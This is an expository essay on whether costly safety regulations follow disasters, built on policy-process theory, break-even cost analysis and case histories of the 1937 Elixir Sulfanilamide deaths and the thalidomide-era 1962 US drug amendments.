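# Catastrophes as the Trigger for Costly Safety Mandates

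## The claim that safety rules follow disasters, and how to test it

A safety mandate is a legal duty to take safety measures, such as testing a drug before sale or fitting trains with automatic brakes. Its cost falls first on the regulated firm. Many of the most expensive mandates became law soon after a disaster. The US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska, and governments around the world changed airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Medicines, nuclear power, chemicals and railways have similar histories. These histories can lead people to believe that legislators will not impose large safety costs until people have died. If they are right, mandates may come too late to prevent a technology's worst accident. This belief is also why some people who worry about artificial intelligence talk of waiting for a "warning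 shot", a limited harm or near miss that shows a much larger danger is real.

The strong form of the claim is that costly safety rules are never adopted without a disaster. The weak form is that a disaster speeds up or enlarges a rule already under way. One costly mandate adopted without a preceding disaster is enough to refute the strong form, at least as a universal law. The weak form is harder to test because most regulated industries have some reform under discussion at any given time, so a determined reader can find a forerunner for nearly every law.

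The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, comes close to the weak form. He argues that events can break deadlocks or accelerate existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves. A rule that a disaster accelerates would have come anyway, perhaps five years later, whereas a deadlocked rule might never have come at all. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) write in *During Disaster* that the Exxon Valdez spill overcame a lengthy legislative deadlock, which puts the Oil Pollution Act in the second group. Work on oil spill law was under way before the tanker ran aground, which fits the weak form. But if Congress would otherwise have gone on failing to agree, the law needed the spill to pass, and the strong form was wrong only about the drafting.

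### The policy window

The most widely used account of why disasters matter comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently of one another. In the problem stream, conditions compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, experts and officials develop proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. Occasionally the three meet and create a short period, which Kingdon called a policy window, when a law can pass.

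Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) summarize the three conditions: a problem has to be commanding attention, a workable solution has to be available, and those in power need both a reason and a chance to adopt it. A disaster draws attention and may well give those in power a reason to act, but it cannot provide a workable bill. Attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution usually has to exist beforehand, and somebody has to be ready to push it. Kingdon calls such people policy entrepreneurs. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them.

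Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for a sudden, widely noticed harm that moves a problem up the political agenda, though he used it more loosely to include powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. In 1997 Birkland proposed a narrower definition, which DeLeo and colleagues adopt. Under this definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, it harms a definable place or community or reveals that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. A near miss can therefore qualify, but a slow accumulation of damage does not. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the news media but did not meet the classic definition, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and experts had expected something like it.

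The word "potential" matters because many disasters change nothing. School shootings in the United States repeatedly draw attention but seldom lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues suggest this is because, on highly conflictual issues, each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem to crowd out the other's. Reaching the agenda and being adopted are separate steps, and *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) traces this distinction through four decades of work on Kingdon's framework. One refinement divides the window into an "agenda window", when a problem is joined to a proposal, and a later "decision window", which may or may not open depending on vetoes, party numbers and bargaining.

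Both sides of such a fight know that time is short. According to Birkland, advocates hurry to present an idea that has so far failed as a solution to the problem the event exposed. Opponents try to slow the process until people are less alarmed and more aware of what the remedy would cost. Delay can therefore defeat a proposal even if nobody has argued against it on its merits.

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report the criticism that researchers apply Kingdon's framework without defining or measuring its concepts consistently. Birkland concedes that his own theory works only in retrospect, since nobody can tell how "focal" an event was until its effects have played out. A test of the claim could therefore become circular. If a focusing event is defined as whatever led to a law, then laws follow focusing events by definition. The remedy is to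 identify disasters by the harm they did and to include those that led to no rule, because a sample of only disasters that led to laws would confirm the claim even if it were false.

### The availability heuristic

Kingdon describes what happens once people are paying attention. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's availability heuristic explains why a disaster changes their estimate of the danger. It is the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Someone who saw a refinery burn on last night's news will think refinery fires are more likely than they did the day before, even though the refineries have not changed.

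Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how this private shortcut can shape the beliefs of a whole public. Suppose two residents of a town say a waste dump is dangerous. A third has doubts but agrees aloud to avoid looking callous. A fourth hears three people agree, doesn't know about the doubts, and sincerely comes to believe it. The fourth resident learned from the apparent beliefs of others (an informational cascade), while the third was protecting a reputation (a reputational cascade). Each new statement of alarm makes the danger easier to call to mind, which leads to more statements. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an "availability cascade" and the activists who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

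Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a site where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. The old canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain. In early 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged that the contamination was not a threat, but local newspapers carried frightening stories, and a resident named Lois Gibbs organized petitions and protests. By August 1978 both the state and President Carter had declared emergencies. People who questioned the alarming health data risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980, with 80 percent of Americans telling pollsters they wanted prompt federal action on abandoned dumps, Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for spending $1.6 billion over five years. By 1994 allocations had reached $13.6 billion. In 1999, Kuran and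 Sunstein still considered it unproven that the site had ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

They chose Love Canal as an example of costly error, though they grant that similar campaigns often do good by forcing a neglected problem into the open. Even in this case, picked to show the power of public alarm, the alarm did not start the legislation. The EPA was already working on an ambitious law about contaminated sites before the news coverage of 1978, although they judge that the publicity was crucial to its passage.

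The two accounts are compatible, but they imply different rules. If Kingdon's window matters most, the new law should resemble whatever proposal was ready, which may or may not fit the accident. If availability matters most, the size of the response should depend more on how vivid the event was than on how large the risk is. Kuran and Sunstein point out that similar countries can settle on quite different views of the same hazard, as France and the United States did with nuclear power.

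Regulators can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a risk before a disaster. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad*, lists disasters that agencies had not taken seriously as possibilities: airliners used as weapons, a massive blowout at a deep-water oil rig, a tsunami that causes a reactor meltdown. An agency that has approved similar projects for years without mishap comes to treat the risk as negligible. On this view, a disaster may correct an estimate that was too low, so a burst of rule-making afterwards is not in itself evidence of panic.

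### How regulators weigh a rule

Whether a rule was worth having is a separate question from why it passed. Economists usually answer it by comparing the rule's compliance cost with the harms it avoids, including deaths. The compliance cost includes money spent, delays and products not made, no matter who ultimately bears it. For example, a carmaker that must fit a camera pays for it first, then recovers some or all of the money from buyers.

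US agencies compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which many people mistake for the price of an actual person's life. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, explains it with the finding that people will pay at most about $90 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If 100,000 people each face that risk, one will die on average. Together they would pay 100,000 × $90, or $9 million, to prevent that death. US agencies used roughly that figure in 2014.

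Regulators sometimes adopt a safety rule even when its estimated cost exceeds the benefits they can quantify. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation finalized a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. It estimated the cost at $546 million to $620 million and the benefits it could quantify at $265 million to $396 million. Its reasons for adopting the rule included the very young age of many victims and the anguish of parents who run over their own children.

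For rare disasters, the number analysts lack is usually the probability. Circular A-4, the federal guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, recommends a "break-even" analysis when important benefits are hard to measure. The agency calculates how small those benefits could be before the rule is no longer worth its cost. For a disaster, an analyst can instead calculate how likely it would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost.

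Let *C* be the rule's cost per year, *L* the loss if the disaster happens, *p* the chance of it happening in a given year without the rule, and *r* the share of that risk which the rule removes. Without the rule, the expected loss each year is *pL*. With it, the expected loss falls to (1 − *r*)*pL*. The benefit is the difference, *rpL*. An article in Slate on homeland security spending gives the same product in words, multiplying the chance of the event, the loss and the reduction a safety measure achieves. The rule breaks even when benefit equals cost, *rpL* = *C*, and so:

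*p* = *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose a disaster would kill 500 people and destroy $5.5 billion of property. At $9 million a life, the deaths count for $4.5 billion, so *L* is $10 billion. A proposed rule costs $100 million a year and would remove half the risk (*r* = 0.5). Then *p* = $100 million / (0.5 × $10 billion) = 0.02, so the rule's benefits exceed its cost if, without it, the disaster would happen more often than about once in 50 years. If the rule removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 10 percent, or once in 10 years. If it removed half the risk but the loss were ten times larger, the threshold would fall to 0.2 percent, or once in 500 years.

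In terms of the formula, a focusing event such as a disaster mostly changes people's estimate of *p*. The rule's cost and effectiveness need not change, yet a proposal that looked extravagant can look cheap a month later.

Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, thinks break-even analysis is most useful when an agency can put an upper or lower bound on the benefits. Farber doubts that agencies set such bounds well, because they tend to exclude too many of the unlikely but very bad outcomes. Suppose the loss in the example has a 90 percent chance of being $1 billion and a 10 percent chance of being $91 billion. The average is still $10 billion and the threshold still 2 percent. An analyst who used only the most likely figure would put the threshold at 20 percent and probably reject the rule.

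The value of *r* is no easier to know. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) notes that none of the methods in the federal guidance inherently addresses the link between a regulation and its anticipated benefits. Someone has to show separately that the rule would work. A break-even probability is best read as what a supporter of the rule must believe, and the reader can then decide whether that belief is reasonable.

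### Four questions for each case

Judging whether a disaster caused a rule, and whether the rule was a good one, requires answering four questions. Had anyone drafted the rule before the disaster? Did it address the cause of the disaster? What did it cost, and who paid? Which parts of it are still in force?

The drafting history bears most directly on the strong and weak forms of the claim. Earlier bills, agency proposals and unheeded recommendations all count as evidence that a rule was under way. The Oil Pollution Act illustrates why it also matters whether they were progressing. If a draft had sat untouched for years, we have to ask what was blocking it and whether anything short of a disaster was likely to change that.

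Comparing a rule's text with what investigators found can show whether the rule addresses the cause of the disaster. Advocates use the political opening after a disaster to pass proposals they already have, which may be meant for a different problem. Such a rule can still do good, but its *r* for a repeat of that disaster could be close to zero. Some responses barely change the rules. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many post-disaster policies send more money to existing institutions without examining how well existing policy has worked.

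The cost of a safety rule is hard to establish. A regulator's forecast may differ from what firms later spend, and no invoices record the cost of delays and abandoned products. Who pays matters politically as well as morally. When a few firms can clearly see what a rule costs them, they have a reason to organize against it, but the people it protects usually cannot tell that it protected them.

That imbalance is one reason to check how much of a rule is still in force years later. The compliance cost recurs every year, while the memory of the disaster fades. People's private estimate of *p* falls again, whether or not the true probability has changed. A legislature can then repeal the rule, or it can leave the text alone and grant exemptions or cut the inspectors' budget until few firms expect a visit.

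## Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In the fall of 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States, many of them children. The following June, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required drug makers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. A bill to reform drug law had already been before Congress for four years when the deaths began, but it did not include the clause on safety evidence, so the case is not a plain example of the weak form of the claim.

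### The poisoning

Doctors had been using sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a tablet or powder against streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, came to sell it as a liquid. In June 1937 a company salesman reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form. The chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity before the company sent out the first of 633 shipments in early September. A few simple animal experiments would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

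Physicians in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association on October 11. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard three days later and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to a recall. By then, Massengill had telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking for the product back, without mentioning that it was lethal. The FDA made the company send a second, blunter message. Inspectors read through sales slips, including 20,000 at one establishment, and tracked down patients whom druggists had recorded only as "Mrs. Jackson (no address)". One inspector found a bottle on a mill worker's grave, where the family had left his medicines according to custom.

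They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made. The rest killed 105 people, according to Wax's *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995). The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* lists the dead as 71 adults and 34 children.

The recall rested on a technicality. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 prohibited adulterated and misbranded drugs but not harmful ones. The law professor David Cavers explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the FDA could not stop the sale of a drug, however lethal, if it met its own standard of potency and had an honest label. Massengill's label was wrong in one respect. It called the drug an "elixir", which means a solution in alcohol, but the drug contained no alcohol. Had the company called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no legal authority to ensure its recovery.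 Massengill's owner denied any responsibility, saying that the firm had been meeting a legitimate professional demand.

### The bill before the deaths

Cavers had helped draft the reform bill in the spring of 1933, at the prompting of Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced it that June and later admitted he had not read all of it. The bill covered food, drugs, cosmetics and advertising, so many groups opposed it. Makers of patent medicines wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize the same product in many places at once. Publishers feared losing advertising revenue. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticide sprays, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on poisons in food.

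Both houses had passed versions of the bill by 1936, but it failed in a dispute over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising. The House rejected a compromise on that point by 190 votes to 70. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House did nothing with it for the rest of the year, even during a short special session in the fall, after the elixir deaths.

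Ballentine judges that by 1937 the parties had settled most of their arguments and only congressional action was lacking. Cavers's more detailed history suggests that more remained in dispute. The dispute over advertising lasted until March 1938, when Congress passed a separate law giving the Federal Trade Commission the job of regulating it. The apple growers were still fighting in May. Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace told Congress he would rather keep the 1906 Act than accept the House committee's provision on court review. A conference of the two houses did not soften that provision until June.

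### How the new drug application worked

None of the earlier drafts required a firm to submit safety evidence before sale. The drafters of 1933 kept the existing arrangement, in which the FDA looked for violations after they occurred. Cavers thought a general licensing system was politically impractical and doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific problems it raised. He concedes that the elixir might well have reached the shops even if one of the earlier bills had become law. But those bills would have helped with the recall, because they would have outlawed drugs that were dangerous when used as labeled.

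Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs during the special session. It barred firms from shipping a drug that was not generally recognized as safe until the secretary of agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, had found it "not unsafe". Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller version. The Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate in May 1938, and the House committee added Chapman's version to the main bill, where it became section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (1938).

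Section 505 applied only to a "new drug". A drug was new if qualified experts did not generally recognize it as safe for the uses on its label. It was also new if they recognized it as safe only because of recent trials and it had not yet been used much outside them. Drugs already on sale under the 1906 Act were exempt as long as their labels still made the same claims about use.

A firm with a new drug had to file an application containing full reports of its safety investigations, a list of components, the exact composition, a description of how and where it would make the drug, any samples the secretary asked for, and the proposed label. The application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing, and the firm could then sell the drug, unless the secretary had postponed the date in writing. The secretary could postpone it to no later than 180 days after filing.

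To block the drug, the secretary had to give the firm notice and the chance of a hearing, and then issue a refusal before the clock ran out. Any one of four findings would do:

- the firm had not carried out adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods;
- the tests showed the drug to be unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe;
- the manufacturing controls could not guarantee its identity, strength, quality and purity;
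- the secretary had too little information to judge its safety.

The firm could appeal to a federal district court, but the court had to accept the secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. The secretary could later suspend an application if experience with patients or new tests showed the drug to be unsafe. Experts testing an unapproved drug could get an exemption. Selling without an effective application was a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine for a first offense.

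Under the 1938 law, the firm had to supply evidence that its drug was safe, and the FDA could refuse the drug if data were missing. If the FDA did not object in time, the firm could start selling the drug. Copeland's own bill would have made the firm wait for a positive finding from the FDA.

The 1938 law would almost certainly have stopped Elixir Sulfanilamide, provided that somebody read the application within 60 days. James Hoge explains in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation* that under the FDA's regulations, a familiar drug became "new" if it had a new solvent, coating, dosage or use. Massengill would therefore have had to apply, and an application without a toxicity test would have failed on the first ground. In the break-even formula, *r* was high for a repeat of the same accident.

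### How officials used the deaths

Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), treat the 1938 Act as a case of the "tragedy narrative" of regulation, in which a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, the public is outraged, and elected officials respond with a law. This account competes with capture theory, which holds that industries shape regulation to serve their own interests. The tragedy narrative leaves out the regulators, who in this case had been campaigning for years.

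The FDA could not legally spend public money on lobbying Congress, so from 1933 it exhibited products it could not act against under the 1906 Act, including a radium tonic and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. According to the FDA's own history, *Part II*, a reporter named the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors". After the elixir deaths, the agency's chief, Walter Campbell, complained publicly that he could proceed only on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding". He pointed out that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had been killing and blinding patients for years, and said such harm would continue until Congress required medicines to be safe.

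A mother wrote to President Roosevelt about the death of her daughter Joan, pleading with him to stop the sale of drugs "that will take little lives". Other victims' mothers also wrote to him, and women's organizations campaigned for the strongest possible law, according to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH). *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter's long history of the FDA, documents how the agency's officials worked to exploit opportunities to expand their influence, according to the Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*.

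The dinitrophenol injuries Campbell mentioned had not led Congress to require safety evidence before sale, perhaps because they accumulated slowly and in scattered places. The elixir killed its victims within about two months and could be traced to one firm, so it fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event much more closely.

According to the FDA's history, a public outcry pushed the bill through Congress. Cavers, who was much closer to events, thought the general public knew almost nothing about the bill. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Both accounts could be true, since newspapers and radio stations covered the poisoning itself widely. People had heard of the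 elixir but not of the legislation, and it took officials, a few members of Congress and the national women's organizations to connect the two.

### Whether Congress would have acted anyway

Cavers writes that there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass. Industry lobbyists also expected one and concentrated on making it narrow. The best evidence for his view is the dispute over advertising, which had killed the bill in 1936. The maneuver that eventually removed that obstacle began in 1937, before anyone had died of the elixir. The House might therefore have passed a food and drug bill in 1938 or soon afterwards even without the deaths.

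In *Commemorating the 80th Anniversary* (2018), FDLI is less sure and finds it hard to say how long the law would have taken without public support, or whether it would have passed at all. President Roosevelt had never made the bill a priority, and the House had twice failed to act on it in 1937. Cavers also calls himself a biased judge because he worked on the bill.

The new-drug clause is more closely tied to the disaster than the rest of the Act. It was absent from five years of drafts, and one of the men who wrote the first draft thought anything so ambitious was out of reach. Within weeks of the deaths a senator introduced it, and the Senate later passed it without debate. Cavers calls the tragedy "directly responsible" for the clause. Another poisoning might have produced it a few years later, but the trigger would still have been a disaster. The Act's most important clause therefore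 fits the strong form of the claim, although the Act as a whole fits the weak form. The case also complicates Kingdon's view that the solution has to exist before the window opens, because the waiting bill was mainly a vehicle for a clause its sponsors added after the accident.

### What it cost, and why it lasted

There is little evidence of the law's early cost. Hoge, whose firm represented the patent-medicine makers' association, expected that almost every drug and cosmetic label in the country would need some change, and some manufacturers had thousands of products. That burden came from the Act's labeling rules, but Hoge also worried about the new-drug clause. He argued that every potent drug harms some patients, and that an overcautious official could have rejected sulfanilamide itself because of its side effects. He thought a refusal might end a useful drug's prospects or delay it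 indefinitely, and that the risk of refusal would discourage firms from developing others. He also disliked making expert opinion the test of safety, since experts had been wrong about Pasteur.

Firms filed more than 13,000 applications between 1938 and 1962, or about 540 a year, according to Oncozine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation*. At the $9 million per life that US agencies used in 2014, the 105 deaths amount to $945 million. If the clause prevented one poisoning of that size every ten years, it was worth roughly $95 million a year, or about $175,000 per application in 2014 money. A basic animal test in the 1930s surely cost far less. But this comparison leaves out Hoge's delayed and abandoned drugs, which could easily be the larger part of the compliance cost.

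The duty to file an application before marketing a new drug is still in force. The Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717, Approved June 25, 1938* reproduces the current section 505(a), which keeps most of the original sentence but now requires "an approval of an application". An application no longer takes effect automatically on the sixtieth day. In 1962 Congress also added a requirement to prove that the drug is effective.

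Even Hoge accepted the purpose of the clause, and a rule is hard to repeal when its natural opponents accept the principle behind it. The exemption for existing drugs probably helped, because it put the cost on products that nobody was selling yet. The move to positive approval gave firms another reason to keep the system. Under the 1938 version, a shortage of FDA staff let drugs through by default, but once a firm needs approval, the same shortage keeps its product off the market.

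### Later poisonings abroad

Diethylene glycol continued to kill people elsewhere. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the World Health Organization count at least 25 poisoning incidents involving it and the related ethylene glycol in 90 years, with more than 1,300 reported deaths (*Contaminated Medicines and Integrity of the Pharmaceutical Excipients Supply Chain*, 2025). At least 66 children died in The Gambia in 2022, and similar incidents in Indonesia and Uzbekistan soon led to another 268 reported deaths.

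Most of the recent cases involved cheap syrups that national regulators had registered for sale, so the lack of a law like that of 1938 does not fully explain them. Watkins chose diethylene glycol deliberately, without knowing that it was poisonous, whereas in many recent cases the poison arrived as a contaminant or under a false name. Traders have put the labels of well-known manufacturers on drums of toxic chemicals and sold them as pharmaceutical ingredients. Some medicine makers bought from brokers they could not trace, and some skipped the required test for impurities.

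A drug application describes the formula and the factory as they are when the firm files it. It offers little protection against a contaminated drum of an ingredient delivered three years later, unless the firm tests each delivery and an inspector checks that it does. UNODC and WHO blame criminal suppliers as well as weak oversight, so enforcement does not explain the whole difference between countries. But a routine test would catch the poison whatever the supplier's motive.

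In October 2025 the WHO issued an alert about three contaminated cough syrups made in India. *WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrups in India* (Eglovitch, 2025) cites a BBC report that at least 20 children had died. Indian regulators found diethylene glycol at up to nearly 500 times the permitted limit, according to The South First's *WHO warns of regulatory gap as toxic cough syrups kill 21 children*. The WHO pointed to a gap in India's screening of medicines sold domestically and warned that contaminated syrup could reach other countries through unregulated channels.

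## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Very few of them were American, because the FDA had not approved the drug under existing law. Congress nevertheless tightened the law in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Economists have argued ever since about whether the new law was worth its cost.

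### Kelsey and the American trials

Thalidomide appealed to doctors because an overdose seemed almost impossible, while barbiturate overdoses were a familiar danger. Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, reports that the drug reached 46 countries and that doctors came to recommend it for morning sickness. In 1961 the German pediatrician Widukind Lenz surveyed the mothers of children with malformed limbs. About 20 percent reported having taken thalidomide, and half did when he asked about the drug by name. Lenz announced his suspicion that November, and the drug left the German market immediately.

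Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States. The agency assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined about a month earlier. In the FDA interview *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann says she thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical data. She returned the application as incomplete before the 1938 Act's 60-day review period ended. The company complained to her superiors, who backed her.

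Early in 1961 Kelsey learned from a British medical journal that some patients taking thalidomide had developed nerve damage. During the war she had studied how drugs cross the placenta, and she asked Richardson-Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The company was still pressing for approval when news of the birth defects broke in Germany. It withdrew the application in March 1962.

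By then thousands of Americans had taken the drug anyway. *Orphans in the Market* explains that before 1962 a firm could send an unapproved drug to any qualified investigator as long as the label said it was for investigational use. The company had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, though the FDA had assumed that only a few dozen were involved. The doctors gave the tablets to as many as 20,000 patients. Tantibanchachai counts at least 207 pregnant women among these patients, while Swann's figure is over 600.

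Swann estimates that about 17 American babies had the typical limb defects, about ten because of the trials and the rest because of tablets that parents had brought from abroad. US Thalidomide Survivors (2023), a campaign group, rejects the FDA's long-standing count of nine trial victims. It represents about 100 people whose mothers, it believes, probably took American-made tablets. The true number may never be known because doctors had no legal duty to record who received the drug.

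### A bill about prices

The 1962 law began as an attack on drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the industry in 1959 and heard about enormous markups. He mainly wanted to change patent law. But a former drug company executive told the subcommittee that the industry's advertising was misleading and, worse, that some of its products didn't work. After that, the hearings turned partly to efficacy.

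Kefauver's bill of 1961 included stronger FDA control over drug testing. Manufacturers, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first. In April 1962 the cardiologist Helen Taussig, who had seen affected children in Europe, described them to FDA staff and later to Congress. A couple of press reports followed, but coverage then faded. Kefauver's bill was losing momentum, so he had his staff leak the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page in July. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* describes the article as a story of tragedy for Europe and triumph for the United States. In August President Kennedy warned Americans that the drug might still be in their medicine cabinets, and he signed the bill on October 10.

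The birth defects had been public knowledge in Germany for eight months before that article. They became a focusing event in the United States only when someone trying to pass a bill gave reporters the story of an American heroine. The bill's price controls did not survive, according to the FDA poster *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, but much of the rest did. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, judged that no such law would almost certainly have passed without thalidomide. If so, thalidomide broke a legislative deadlock, as the Exxon Valdez spill did for oil spill law.

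### What the law required

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* made these main changes:

- A firm had to supply "substantial evidence" that a new drug had the effect its label claimed. The law defined this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts.
- A firm could not sell a new drug until the government had approved it. Officials had 180 days to approve the application or offer a hearing.
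- The government could make human trials conditional on earlier tests, including tests on animals. It could also require each investigator to sign an agreement to supervise the patients and not to pass the drug to other doctors.
- Investigators had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent, except where they thought this was not feasible or was against the patient's interests.
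- After approval, a firm had to keep records of experience with the drug and report it. Officials could suspend approval immediately if they found an imminent hazard.

The law also moved control of prescription drug advertising to the FDA. Much of the compliance cost came from how the FDA interpreted "substantial evidence". The agency came to expect randomized, double-blind trials, in which patients are randomly chosen to receive the drug and neither they nor their doctors know who is getting it.

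### Whether it fitted the cause

The efficacy requirement had little to do with the harm. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof that it worked would not have kept it off any market. Kelsey delayed its approval using a power that dated from 1938. Critics can fairly say that Congress responded to a safety disaster with a rule about efficacy.

The best reply is that many of the American injuries came from the trials, which the law brought under control. A firm that had to report to the FDA and sign up each investigator could not easily have distributed tablets to 1,200 doctors unnoticed. With proper records, officials could also have traced the patients as soon as the danger was known. The other trial rules seem less likely to have helped. A consent form would have told women that the drug was experimental, but it could not have warned them that the drug might harm a fetus,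 because nobody running the trials knew that.

Animal tests might have missed the danger too. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, reports that 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal it. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. Gieringer, who wanted the FDA to inform patients rather than restrict them, estimates that approval would have harmed 10,000 to 19,000 people in the United States. But he thinks the country escaped largely by luck. Kelsey's delay protected Americans because people elsewhere took the drug first. If every regulator had been as slow, the warning might have come from birth defects in the United States.

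### Peltzman's estimate

The justification for the efficacy rule must therefore be instead that it spares patients from drugs that don't work. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure that benefit and compare it with the value of useful drugs that never reached the market.

Peltzman first estimated how many drugs firms would have introduced without the law. He assumed that firms respond to demand after a lag, and he measured demand using data including prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict drug introductions in the years that followed. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) gives the result as 41 new chemical entities a year without the law and 16 with it. A new chemical entity is a compound that nobody has marketed before, as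 opposed to a new dose or brand name for an old one. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

Peltzman found little evidence that the 60 percent fall in new drugs had spared patients ineffective ones. Ratings from hospitals, state welfare panels and the American Medical Association suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. Drugs approved after 1962 also held their sales no better than earlier drugs as doctors gained experience with them, though better sales would be expected if the law was screening out ineffective drugs.

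According to Gieringer, Peltzman put the amendments' cost to consumers at $350 million to $450 million and their benefit at $100 million, a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all prescription drug purchases. One objection is that this method values drugs by what people spend on them, and so assumes that buyers can tell good drugs from bad, which is the point in dispute. Gieringer notes that worthless patent medicines have often sold extremely well.

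### Other reasons for the fall

A more serious weakness is that Peltzman attributed the entire gap to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that his model included demand but not supply. Any other change around 1962 would therefore look like an effect of the amendments.

The FDA argued that new drugs declined because the boom of the 1950s had used up the promising research leads. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that thalidomide itself had made doctors and firms more cautious, and that fewer adventurous drugs would have gone into testing even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Safety testing was also becoming more sophisticated and more expensive, regardless of the new law. Gieringer adds that the decline began some months before the amendments took effect and that a similar one occurred abroad. The trend may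 be much older. The Independent Institute's *The Decline in R&D Efficiency in the Drug Industry* reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending has halved about every nine years since 1950.

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate these explanations. British firms drew on the same science, and thalidomide had harmed British children, so exhausted research leads and greater caution should have affected both countries. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. The table shows how many new chemical entities each country's laboratories produced per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

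| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

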